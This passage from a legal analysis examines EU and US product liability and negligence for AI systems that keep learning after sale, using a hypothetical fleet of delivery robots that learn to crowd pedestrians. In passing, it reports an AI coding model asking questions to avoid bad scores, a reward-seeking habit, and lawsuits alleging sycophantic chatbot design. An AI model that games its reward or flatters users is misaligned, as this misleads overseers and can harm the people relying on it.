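A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires, and under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manual telling the grocer's manager that the robots might learn to pass too close would have made the grocer liable in England, but it would not protect the maker from liability in the EU.

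Under Article 7(2)(c), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product is affected by any ability to keep learning or gain new features after the sale. This is one factor among several, so learned behaviour isn't automatically a defect. It can be an improvement, as when a robot learns a shorter route.

Recital 32 sounds stricter than Article 7, under which a product is defective only if it is less safe than people may expect. The recital says that people may expect makers to design software so that it does not behave dangerously, and that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Since the Article 7 test still applies, this does not make the maker liable for every harmful thing a product learns. The recital makes most sense as a rule that a maker cannot escape liability on the ground that the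 product learned the behaviour itself. Izquierdo Grau reads it this way too.

That does not settle what safety people can expect from a program that learns by itself, a question the law professor Andrew Tettenborn put to Bertuzzi. Izquierdo Grau reports two answers from other legal writers.

María Luisa Atienza Navarro would have courts ask whether a product's ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a person doing the same job. This test is easy to understand and stops courts from demanding perfection. But it could excuse a dangerous learned behaviour because the product is safe overall. If human couriers on the same rounds had a 20% yearly chance of injuring someone, a robot fleet with a 10% chance would halve the risk and might pass, even though it had grown more dangerous since it was supplied and a simple setting would have prevented that.

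Inmaculada Herbosa Martínez and Susana Navas Navarro prefer a test under which a product is defective if the maker had a reasonable alternative that would have avoided or reduced the unpredictable behaviour. The robots' maker loses under this test because it could have set a minimum passing distance that the nightly update cannot lower. The test suits learning systems better because it depends on how the maker set up the learning, and the maker can't list in advance every habit that might result. But somebody has to come up with the alternative, which is much harder for a large language model than for the robots. The test also brings product liability closer to asking whether the maker was careless, a question strict liability was meant to avoid. The directive adopts neither test, and a court could reasonably use both as evidence of what the public may expect.

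Izquierdo Grau also classifies the ways learning can go wrong. The data may be inaccurate or out of date. The algorithm may choose badly, as when a navigation system ignores traffic although the driver asked for the fastest route. Or the product may perform a newly learned function badly. The robots don't fit easily into any of these categories. Their data were accurate, since people really did step aside, they didn't disobey anyone, and driving was not a new function. They learned the behavior their maker had rewarded, much as Cursor's Composer did when it asked questions to avoid bad scores. A list of learning defects should therefore include a badly chosen goal.

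### Does the rule cover only generative AI?

Izquierdo Grau claims that article 7(2)(c) concerns only "generative" AI, by which he means systems that keep learning. This reading would determine the outcome of many cases if a court accepted it. He also concludes that products with non-generative AI cannot change their characteristics once on the market.

The factory camera and the delivery robots show that the converse is wrong. Someone who applied the label literally would include a frozen image generator and exclude the robots, which is the opposite of what he wants.

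The claim would hold if "generative" meant "able to learn after release", but it would then only repeat article 7(2)(c). The article refers to *any* ability to learn or to acquire new features, which is wide enough to include an agent whose weights stay fixed while its memory fills up. Leaving a frozen system without a memory outside this factor matters little, because such a system can still be defective for other reasons, such as bad training before release.

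### Control after the sale

Product liability traditionally depended on the product's condition on the day it left the factory. That rule would not cover behaviour that a system took five months to learn, so the directive extends liability to defects that arise while the product remains within the "manufacturer's control".

Article 4(5) defines control broadly. A maker has control if it supplies components or updates, or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company, whether or not it does. The robots' maker was still able to send updates on the night before the accident, so it had control then, even if it had sent none since the sale.

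Under article 7(2)(e), the court applies the standard of safety from the moment when the product left the maker's control. If control never ended, the relevant moment is when the damage occurred, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's document. The robots therefore have to meet the safety expectations of the sixth month, when they were passing people at 0.3 metres. Gerhard Wagner, whom Izquierdo Grau cites, would apply the later date only to software and judge the hardware as it was when sold. That seems sensible, since an update cannot strengthen physical parts such as wheels.

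Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control ignores how software works, because its features depend on how people use it. He has a point about users' influence, and a maker that can send an update may not know what a fleet in another city has learned. But the maker can also use an update to limit what the robots may learn, or to switch learning off, so it has more control than the maker of an ordinary trolley.

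The rule does not oblige anyone to issue updates, as recital 51 makes clear, but a maker that chooses not to must pay for the consequences. Giving up the ability to send updates would let the maker escape only part of this liability, because a machine that keeps learning and that nobody can correct seems defective from the day it is sold.

### Two defences

The maker's natural defence is that the robots were fine when it sold them. Article 11(1)(c) allows this defence if the maker proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The maker could easily prove this here, because the robots kept 0.8 metres away in the first month.

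Under Article 11(2), the maker cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, a related digital service, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the maker's control. Recital 50 mentions "machine-learning algorithms" in this context, so the exception very likely covers defects caused by the robots' nightly updates. The maker keeps the defence if it supplied a safety update and the owner did not install it.

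The pedestrian has a second answer to the defence. The defect can be described as the crowding, which came later, or as a learning process with no minimum distance, which was there from the start. The defence does not apply to the second description. Because this answer does not depend on the maker's control, it matters most for products that have left that control, but a careful lawyer would plead both answers.

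A maker may also escape liability under article 11(1)(e), the development risk defence, if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker that didn't know because it didn't look can't rely on the defence. For a product that keeps learning, the date at which knowledge is assessed is crucial. The article mentions both the time of sale and the period of control, and a maker might argue that it can choose between them. The German bill rules that out. A maker that keeps control must follow developments in science and correct defects that later become discoverable, or lose the defence.

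In the robots' case the defence fails on any relevant date, because their own log recorded the rise in near-contacts. It might succeed for a language model whose dangerous habit appears only in rare conversations and that passes every test known at the time, which would leave the injured person without compensation. Article 18 lets member states close this gap by keeping older rules that exclude the defence or by adding new ones for particular products in the public interest. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Germany excludes it only for genetic engineering, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A maker could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable habit.

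### Getting the evidence and using it

The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which would be hopeless if the maker could withhold earlier versions of the software. Under article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence clearly, and under recital 42 that evidence includes documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. In the robot case, the maker might have to produce a chart of passing distance by month instead of 150 files of weights.

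Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if the grocer alone holds the log, the pedestrian depends on national rules about getting documents from third parties. A disclosure order also cannot recover earlier versions that the maker has deleted.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant cannot show. It presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should.
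- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm. Recital 46 includes a product that lacks legally required logging, and breaches of the EU AI Act's monitoring duties may also become relevant here.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

Whether the robot malfunctioned is debatable, since it drove just as it had learned to. The pedestrian would do better to rely on disclosure and the presumption in article 10(3). Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, and being knocked over is typical of a machine that passes too close. The maker may try to rebut this, but the habit caused about seven in nine near-contacts, which is evidence against the maker.

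Article 10(4) adds a presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. They need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants can show that an AI system is hard to explain without explaining how it works. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor at the University of Vienna, called the provision a "loose cannon" in Bertuzzi's article because nobody can tell how national courts will apply it. The wording may also differ between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop "excessive", which would make the presumption easier to get. In every country the maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

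### The ten-year limit, and products that become new

The right to compensation under the directive expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless the injured person has sued by then. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Within these limits, a person must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable business.

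A fixed period is poorly suited to systems that keep learning, because it can end soon after a system develops a dangerous behavior. If the maker sold the robots in January 2027, the period ends in January 2037. If the robots started crowding people in 2036 and injured someone a month after the deadline, the victim would have no claim under the directive, even though the behavior was less than two years old.

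Izquierdo Grau proposes reading article 17 together with article 7(2)(e), so that the ten-year period starts when the product leaves the maker's control. The result is attractive, but a court that adopted it would be rewriting the text, because article 17 sets its own starting dates and article 7 is about defects. The period would also never start for a product that the maker can always update. The European Law Institute had proposed that the limit should not protect a maker against machine-learning damage unless the maker proved that the defect already existed at the time of sale, but the legislature did not adopt this proposal. Izquierdo Grau accepts that ten years may be enough, given how quickly technology goes out of date and how strongly insurers prefer a fixed end date.

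Under the directive, a substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period, because it makes the product legally new. The period runs from the date on which the modified product becomes available or enters service. Under recital 40, this includes a modification "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and the product counts as newly available when the change actually happens.

The change must be substantial. Product safety law may set the threshold. Where it doesn't, article 4(18) requires that the change affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and that it alter the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. The change in the robots clearly meets the second requirement. It probably meets the first as well, if the distance they keep from people counts as part of their performance and the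 maker's assessment did not mention that this distance might shrink.

Oddly, this means that a maker that foresaw the drift keeps its original ten-year liability period, while one that never considered it faces a new period. Foresight is less of an advantage than it seems, though, because the maker's own assessment would be good evidence that it knew of the danger and did not remove it.

A worse problem is deciding when the substantial change happened. The robots' habit grew so gradually that no single night's change was substantial. A court could add the changes together and choose the night when the total became large enough, but the choice would be fairly arbitrary. The date hardly matters for the robots, because the accident happened within the first year, but it could decide a case about a medical system that drifted over nine years.

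Recital 40 may also bring older systems under the new rules. Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. But if a fleet from November 2026 changes substantially through learning in 2027, it is arguably a new product that entered service in 2027, and the new directive covers it. However, article 2 depends on when someone "placed" the product on the market, which the definitions limit to the first time, and the machine is physically the same one. The German bill's transitional clause repeats the dates without dealing with modified products. The argument for the new rules is stronger, since a product that counts as new for the ten-year limit should count as new for the other rules too, but a court will have to settle the question.

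### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

Under article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A business can also count as a manufacturer by developing a product for its own use or by selling a product under its own name.

Merely using a system does not make someone its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. Switching on a feature that the maker built is not much different. The grocer's data changed the robots, but the maker had offered the feature for that purpose and so consented to the change. The change therefore remains within the maker's control.

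The position is less clear when a deployer retrains a system without the maker's consent but the maker can still send updates. Under article 4(5) of the directive, the ability to send updates is enough to keep the modification within the maker's control, so the deployer is not a manufacturer. Under the German bill, the deployer is a manufacturer because the maker did not consent. The German version is more sensible, because a business that secretly retrains a robot should be liable for the result. But the directive does not let member states depart from its rules, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the German version does so.

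The question arises most often with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some fall outside the directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects, and the original developer is not. A large company that releases weights as part of its business may not qualify for the exemption, particularly if the licence restricts use.

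It is unclear whether a company that releases an open-weight model still controls the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Its licence probably permits modification, which looks like consent. But if a general licence were enough, a developer would be responsible for whatever strangers did to its model, and no deployer that retrained one would become a manufacturer through article 8(2). Recital 18 suggests a narrower idea of consent, under which a maker doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. A court could well extend that to a licence addressed to the whole world. A deployer that substantially retrains an open-weight model and uses it in its business would then be the manufacturer of the result.

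| What the deployer does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Uses the system, with the maker's learning feature on or off | No |
| Trains it with tools the maker provides for that purpose | Probably not, unless it sells the result under its own name or has in effect developed a new product |
| Substantially retrains it without consent, while the maker can still send updates | Yes under the German bill; doubtful under the directive's own definition |
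| Substantially retrains a downloaded open-weight model for its own business | Probably yes |
| Builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells | Yes |

A modifier has one special defence, which is to prove that the defect concerns a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who replaces a robot's wheels can use this defence, but someone who retrains all of a model's weights will find it hard to do so, because there may be no unaffected part.

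The original developer may be liable as well. If a carmaker integrates a commercial model into a car and a defect in the model makes the car defective, the injured person can claim from both the carmaker and the model's developer. The two can then argue about who bears the cost. Small software firms may agree with the carmaker in advance that the carmaker will not claim the money back from them.

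### Losses left out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It covers the financial consequences of that damage, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Much remains outside:

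- Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) uses the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would make the seller of a branded agent pay for an injury but not for lost money.
- Discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they lead to damage that the directive does cover. The clients of the insurance agent in Wilf-Townsend's example would still get nothing.
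- Property that people use exclusively for professional purposes. A laptop for both work and home is covered.
- Data used for professional purposes, even if only partly. The files on that laptop may therefore be excluded although the laptop is not.
- The defective product itself.

Victims can still claim for these losses under other national laws, where they exist. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but later withdrew it, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the renewed calls for a replacement. The gap is largest for learning software that has no physical body, because a software agent that learns harmful behaviour is more likely to lose someone's savings, whereas a robot usually does harm by hitting people or objects.

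### Which countries have the new rules

All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive, and many will be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany's parliament passed its bill on 8 October, and according to Januschewsky the law was promulgated on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

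In Reed Smith's survey from the summer of 2026, eleven countries besides Germany had drafts. The Netherlands and Slovakia were furthest along and expected to finish in the autumn. Seven other countries, including Austria, France and Ireland, had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

A country that misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law breaches EU law, but the directive still does not directly bind private companies there. Courts must interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Beyond that, an injured person may have to claim compensation from the state.

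### The robot case

If the maker sold the fleet in January 2027 and the accident happened in Germany, the pedestrian should recover the 60,000 euros from the maker.

The robots are products, and their crowding makes them less safe than the public is entitled to expect of machines that share the pavement with people. A fixed minimum distance would have been a reasonable alternative. If the court instead compared the robots with human couriers, the maker might succeed, but it would need figures showing that its robots were substantially safer. The maker cannot rely on the habit having formed after the sale, because the habit came from software within its control. It also cannot argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because the robots were recording it. The court would presume that the crowding caused the accident. The directive covers all of the loss because it follows from a bodily injury.

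Under article 13, a third party's failure does not reduce what the maker owes the pedestrian, so the maker cannot lower its liability by arguing that the grocer switched on the feature and never read the log. It also doesn't help the maker that four in ten such accidents would have happened even with monitoring. That figure might matter to a grocer trying to prove that supervision would have made no difference, but in a claim against the maker, the comparison is with robots that had never learned to crowd people.

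The grocer is not a manufacturer, because it used the learning feature as the maker intended. It may still be liable under other rules, which the directive does not affect. If Germany had extended its animal law to robots, the pedestrian could claim from either the grocer or the maker, but could not collect the 60,000 euros twice.

If the maker had sold the same fleet in November 2026, the pedestrian's claim would be riskier. The 1985 directive would apply, and it contains no exception for software that the maker still controls, so the maker could argue that a robot that kept 0.8 metres away on delivery had no defect. The pedestrian would have to persuade the court that five months of learning had turned the robot into a new product, or that a robot free to learn any passing distance was defective when it was sold. The second argument is safer because it does not depend on recital 40.

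## The maker's liability in the United States: products that change after sale

If the robot knocked down the pedestrian in an American city instead of a German one, the maker's liability would depend mostly on state law. Many state courts follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that has no equivalent of the EU's rule on manufacturer's control. An American court would normally consider whether the robot was defective when the maker sold it, and at that time it kept 0.8 metres from everyone.

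### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, as when one robot in a thousand leaves the factory with a loose sensor. The maker is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care. A product has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, so the defect affects every unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

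Makers are strictly liable, in the full sense, only for manufacturing defects. Courts usually judge designs and warnings by what a reasonable maker would have done. Herbosch (2025) concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* that the law of design defects does not generally impose strict liability at all.

The crowding is not like a loose sensor, since the whole fleet did it and the learning worked as the maker intended. The pedestrian's natural claim is therefore defective design. A claim about warnings is possible but weaker. The maker could have told the grocer that the robots might learn to pass too close, but the pedestrian would have to show that this would have made a difference, and a grocer that never opened its log may not have opened the manual either. (Some states also require makers to warn of dangers that they discover after the sale.)

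Herbosch and the Restatement's commentary differ on whether a warning can protect the maker from the design claim. Herbosch suggests that a developer may avoid liability by adequately warning the people who use or oversee the system, even if the injured person never sees the warning. Under the commentary, a warning that leaves a significant risk in place is no substitute for a safer design that is reasonably available. That seems right for bystanders, who can't act on a warning in someone else's manual.

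### The day of sale

Under the Restatement (Third), a maker is liable for a defective product only if it was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". This makes sense for a ladder, because the maker can't stop the owner from sawing off a rung or leaving it in the rain for years, and the rule keeps the maker from having to pay for what other people did.

Herbosch points out that any training by the deployer after the sale may make it difficult or even impossible to prove that the defect existed when the maker sold the system. The grocer's robots learned to crowd people from the grocer's own data, so the maker could defend itself by showing the jury that a new robot keeps 0.8 metres away from people.

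The pedestrian's best answer, also available in the EU, is that the learning process was itself defective. If a car's brakes wear out after a thousand miles, they were defective when the dealer sold it, even though the car stopped well then. The robots likewise lacked a minimum passing distance from the start.

This answer depends on what counts as the product. Herbosch describes a broad definition, which includes the training process, and a narrow one, which includes only the parameters and operations that turn inputs into outputs at a given moment. Under the narrow definition, the robot in its sixth month is arguably not the product the grocer bought. Herbosch thinks the choice of definition may depend on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. The broad definition fits the robots better, because the grocer bought a machine with a learning feature.

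The maker might also argue that the grocer altered the robots, which can be a defence in many states. That argument is weak if the grocer only turned on a switch that the maker had provided.

Focusing on the learning process leaves a gap when the maker set every limit that seemed sensible at the time, but the robots still learned something dangerous that nobody could have foreseen. In the EU, a maker that can still send updates has to meet the safety expectations that apply on the day of the accident. In most American states, the design claim would probably fail, even if the maker could have corrected the robots quickly.

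The rule protects makers of hosted software less. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, and each release is arguably a new distribution. If a version has already learned dangerous behavior when Cursor releases it, the defect exists at the time of distribution. The robots' nightly updates are different because the fleet makes them without a new release from the maker.

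### Two tests for a bad design

American courts mainly use two tests for design defects, and some states use both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The pedestrian was not the buyer, but some states extend strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, as Florida's Supreme Court did in 1976. People expect a grocery robot not to knock them over, even if, as the maker could object, they may have no settled expectations about machines that retrain themselves overnight. The pedestrian should also argue that a buyer on the day of sale would have expected the robots not to learn to knock people over. The test is less useful when a design is too technical for consumers to judge from everyday experience.

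The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In the Restatement's version, the claimant must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

The pedestrian can propose a minimum passing distance of 0.8 metres, in a part of the software that the nightly update cannot change. The robots could still learn which routes are quick and which customers are slow to answer the door. If this limit had kept near-contacts at 2 per 1,000 trips instead of 9, and injuries rise and fall with near-contacts, the yearly chance of an injury would have been about 2.2% instead of 10%. With a loss of 60,000 euros per injury, the saving is:

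(0.10 − 0.022) × 60,000 ≈ 4,700 euros a year

On these figures, the limit is worth having unless slower deliveries and extra programming cost more than about 4,700 euros a year for this fleet. The programming should be cheap, since the maker can write the limit once and use it in every fleet it sells.

The maker's best reply is that a robot that must always keep 0.8 metres away from people might get stuck on a narrow pavement, perhaps in front of someone in a wheelchair. The pedestrian would do better to propose a limit that applies only while the robot is moving, so that it can stop and let people pass. This would cause some delay, which the court would have to take into account.

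Herbosch points out that this test may require the victim of a self-driving car crash to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular kind of crash, and there are far too many possible crashes to test them all. The pedestrian can largely avoid this problem, because a minimum distance blocks every way of learning to pass at 0.3 metres, whether or not anybody predicted that people would step aside. Claimants in other cases should look for similar limits, but they will find fewer when the harm comes from conversation, because a rule such as "don't encourage a delusion" can't be expressed as a measurement.

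Even with a good alternative design, the claimant must persuade the jury that the original was not reasonably safe. The maker may compare its robots with human couriers, which Herbosch accepts as one consideration but not the only one. California law is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

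The pedestrian should win against the maker under either test. Collecting the full 60,000 euros may be harder than in Germany, because juries in many states can assign part of the responsibility to the grocer, and in some of those states the maker then pays only its own share. Herbosch doubts the argument, which Tesla tried after an accident with a semi-autonomous car, that a deployer's carelessness releases the developer altogether. He also thinks releasing developers would be bad policy, because it would give them a reason to build systems that highlight the deployer's mistakes instead of preventing harm.

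### Judging a system without looking inside it

The pedestrian can make this case without explaining how any weight in the model changed. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that this is true of AI cases more widely, because the design-defect standard, like the objective standard of reasonable conduct in negligence, does not depend on a state of mind or on how the system reached its decision. They are responding to the many writers who worry about the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can look inside a system and see why it acted as it did.

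The argument works well for the robots because the safer design is obvious without knowing how they work internally. With a large language model, a claimant may need to understand a good deal about how the model works internally before suggesting a different way to train it.

A claimant who cannot identify the flaw may be able to rely on product liability's malfunction doctrine, which the legal scholar Ramakrishnan would extend to negligence. The doctrine allows a jury to infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. But the jury has to infer that the defect existed at the time of sale, and when a system has been learning for months, the maker can blame data the system learned from after the sale.

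Abraham and Sharkey also reject a single liability rule for all AI. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. That is sensible because a robot and a hosted writing assistant learn so differently, but it will lead to disputes over which rule applies, for example when a robot runs into someone while giving them bad directions.

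Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability can deal with technologies that learn. Her model is medical products, which are subject to both federal regulation and product liability. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* (2025) summarises her account of how the US Food and Drug Administration has shifted its emphasis from approving AI products before sale to monitoring them afterwards. She sees product liability as an important deterrent while the new system takes shape. The time-of-sale rule weakens that deterrent for products that change after approval, unless courts accept that a learning process can itself be defective.

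### Bad data as a faulty part

Herbosch proposes making developers' liability stricter, partly by reclassifying training data. On the narrow definition, a model's parameters are the product and training data resembles a component used to make them. A model trained on bad data then has a manufacturing defect, like a product made with bad steel, and the developer is liable however careful it was. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats data this way.

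His argument extends fairly easily to data gathered in use when the maker collects the data, retrains the system and releases the result, as Cursor does with Composer. If corrupt data from users' sessions produced a dangerous version, it would be hard to explain why the same data would count as a faulty component before the first release but not afterwards.

The comparison with bad steel is much less convincing for the delivery robots, whose data was accurate. It would work better if a dirty sensor had recorded a distance of 0.3 metres as 0.8, but the "manufacturing" would still have happened while the grocer was using the robots, months after the sale. The narrow definition also undermines the pedestrian's best argument, that the learning process was part of the product from the beginning.

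Treating learned habits as manufacturing defects could also discourage makers from setting safety limits. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, so a robot that passes people at 0.3 metres has one only if its maker intended it to keep farther away. A maker that wrote down a safe distance could face strict liability, while one that never considered the matter could say that its robots were behaving as designed. A design-defect claim is better for habits learned in use because it treats the missing limit as the maker's responsibility.

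### Is software a product?

A robot is plainly a product, but a chatbot may not be. The Restatement (Third) defines products mainly as tangible goods, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the claims she considered to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not the ideas and expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage,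 to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

These rulings decided only whether the case could continue. The judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The National Law Review notes that the court refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, and the case ended without a trial. The decision is influential, but other courts don't have to follow it.

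The ruling did not depend on learning after release, but its distinction would help in a case that did. Suppose a companion chatbot learns from users' reactions to make them feel guilty about logging off. The harm comes through words, but a claimant could object to the maker's decision to reward longer conversations. Under Judge Conway's approach, that complaint about design has a better chance of succeeding than a complaint about any particular sentence.

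### The suits against OpenAI

By June 2026, OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to Stan. In one of the best known, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to do it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family's claims rely partly on the consumer-expectation test. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

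California has grouped some of these suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title does not mean a court has ruled that ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and gave it a "sycophantic design", meaning it flatters and agrees with users too readily.

The rulings so far have mostly dealt with procedure and evidence. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit against OpenAI alongside a similar case in state court. The claims include strict liability, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the judge decided only that the state case might not resolve everything. Also in April, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to hand over an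 alleged stalker's chat logs and ruled that his account would stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

*OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 6 December 2026) reports the latest ruling, which is also about evidence. A federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia, with most redactions removed. In a suit over a system that learns, the claimant would need both the conversations and the version of the system used in them, including anything in its memory.

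OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Eight more states sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas then sued under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Proving that OpenAI misled the public would not establish that ChatGPT's design is defective.

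None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT is a defective product, and none depends on learning after release. Such learning is most likely to become an issue over ChatGPT's memory, because a claimant could argue that months of stored notes made its answers more dangerous and that OpenAI should have limited what ChatGPT could store.

### Bills that would settle part of the question

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law for harm the systems cause. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* calls it the first federal bill to do so explicitly. It had not become law by late September 2026, when several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents,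 according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their proposal concerned misuse of AI systems, so it might do little for someone injured by a properly used delivery robot.

New Jersey's narrower Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and that two weeks later a committee approved it and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

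Defining AI as a product by law would spare claimants from having to argue that software is one, but it would not by itself change the date as of which a court judges whether the product was defective. To deal with systems that keep learning, a legislature would also need something like the EU's rule on the manufacturer's control.

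## Negligence: liability for failing to take reasonable care

An American pedestrian who wants compensation from the grocer can't easily use product liability, because the grocer neither made nor sold the robots. The usual claim against such a business is negligence, which applies to almost anyone whose conduct puts other people at risk. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

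The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates damage of that kind.

### Who owes a duty

Duty of care is rarely hard to establish when a machine injures someone. A business that sends heavy robots along a pavement has to take care not to hurt the people walking there, and so does the company that designed the robots. Abungu (2026) proposes that courts settle duty for whole categories of AI cases, in terms that favour claimants, and reserve close examination of the facts for breach and causation. That seems right for systems that learn. Whether the business should have checked its robots is a question of breach, and a court can't answer it well while still deciding whether the business had to take care at all.

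Users also owe a duty of care, but most can easily meet it. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from Cursor's Tab model helps train it, but no reasonable person would expect accepting it to hurt a stranger. The insurance agent in Wilf-Townsend's example, whose everyday use taught a tool to discriminate, was probably not careless either, at least until clients began to complain.

The duty is much narrower for financial and emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. The customer could sue a human salesperson for fraud, but software can't commit a tort, and the developer normally has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. The customer may therefore have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and proposes a new duty to take care not to release agents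 that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives some support for this. New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known of a special risk of fraud from the employee's past behaviour. A company whose AI agent has been learning to mislead customers, and whose records show it, would be in much the same position.

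### Choices that can be careless

A claimant has to point to something the defendant did or failed to do. Learning systems offer several candidates.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | When it is likely to be careless |
|---|---|---|
| Switching learning on | The deployer, or the maker if learning is on by default | The system works near people and nobody has planned how to check what it learns |
| Choosing the data and the goal | The maker, or a deployer that trains the system itself | The data are unreliable, or the goal rewards an obviously risky habit |
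| Setting no limits | The maker | A cheap fixed limit would have blocked the danger |
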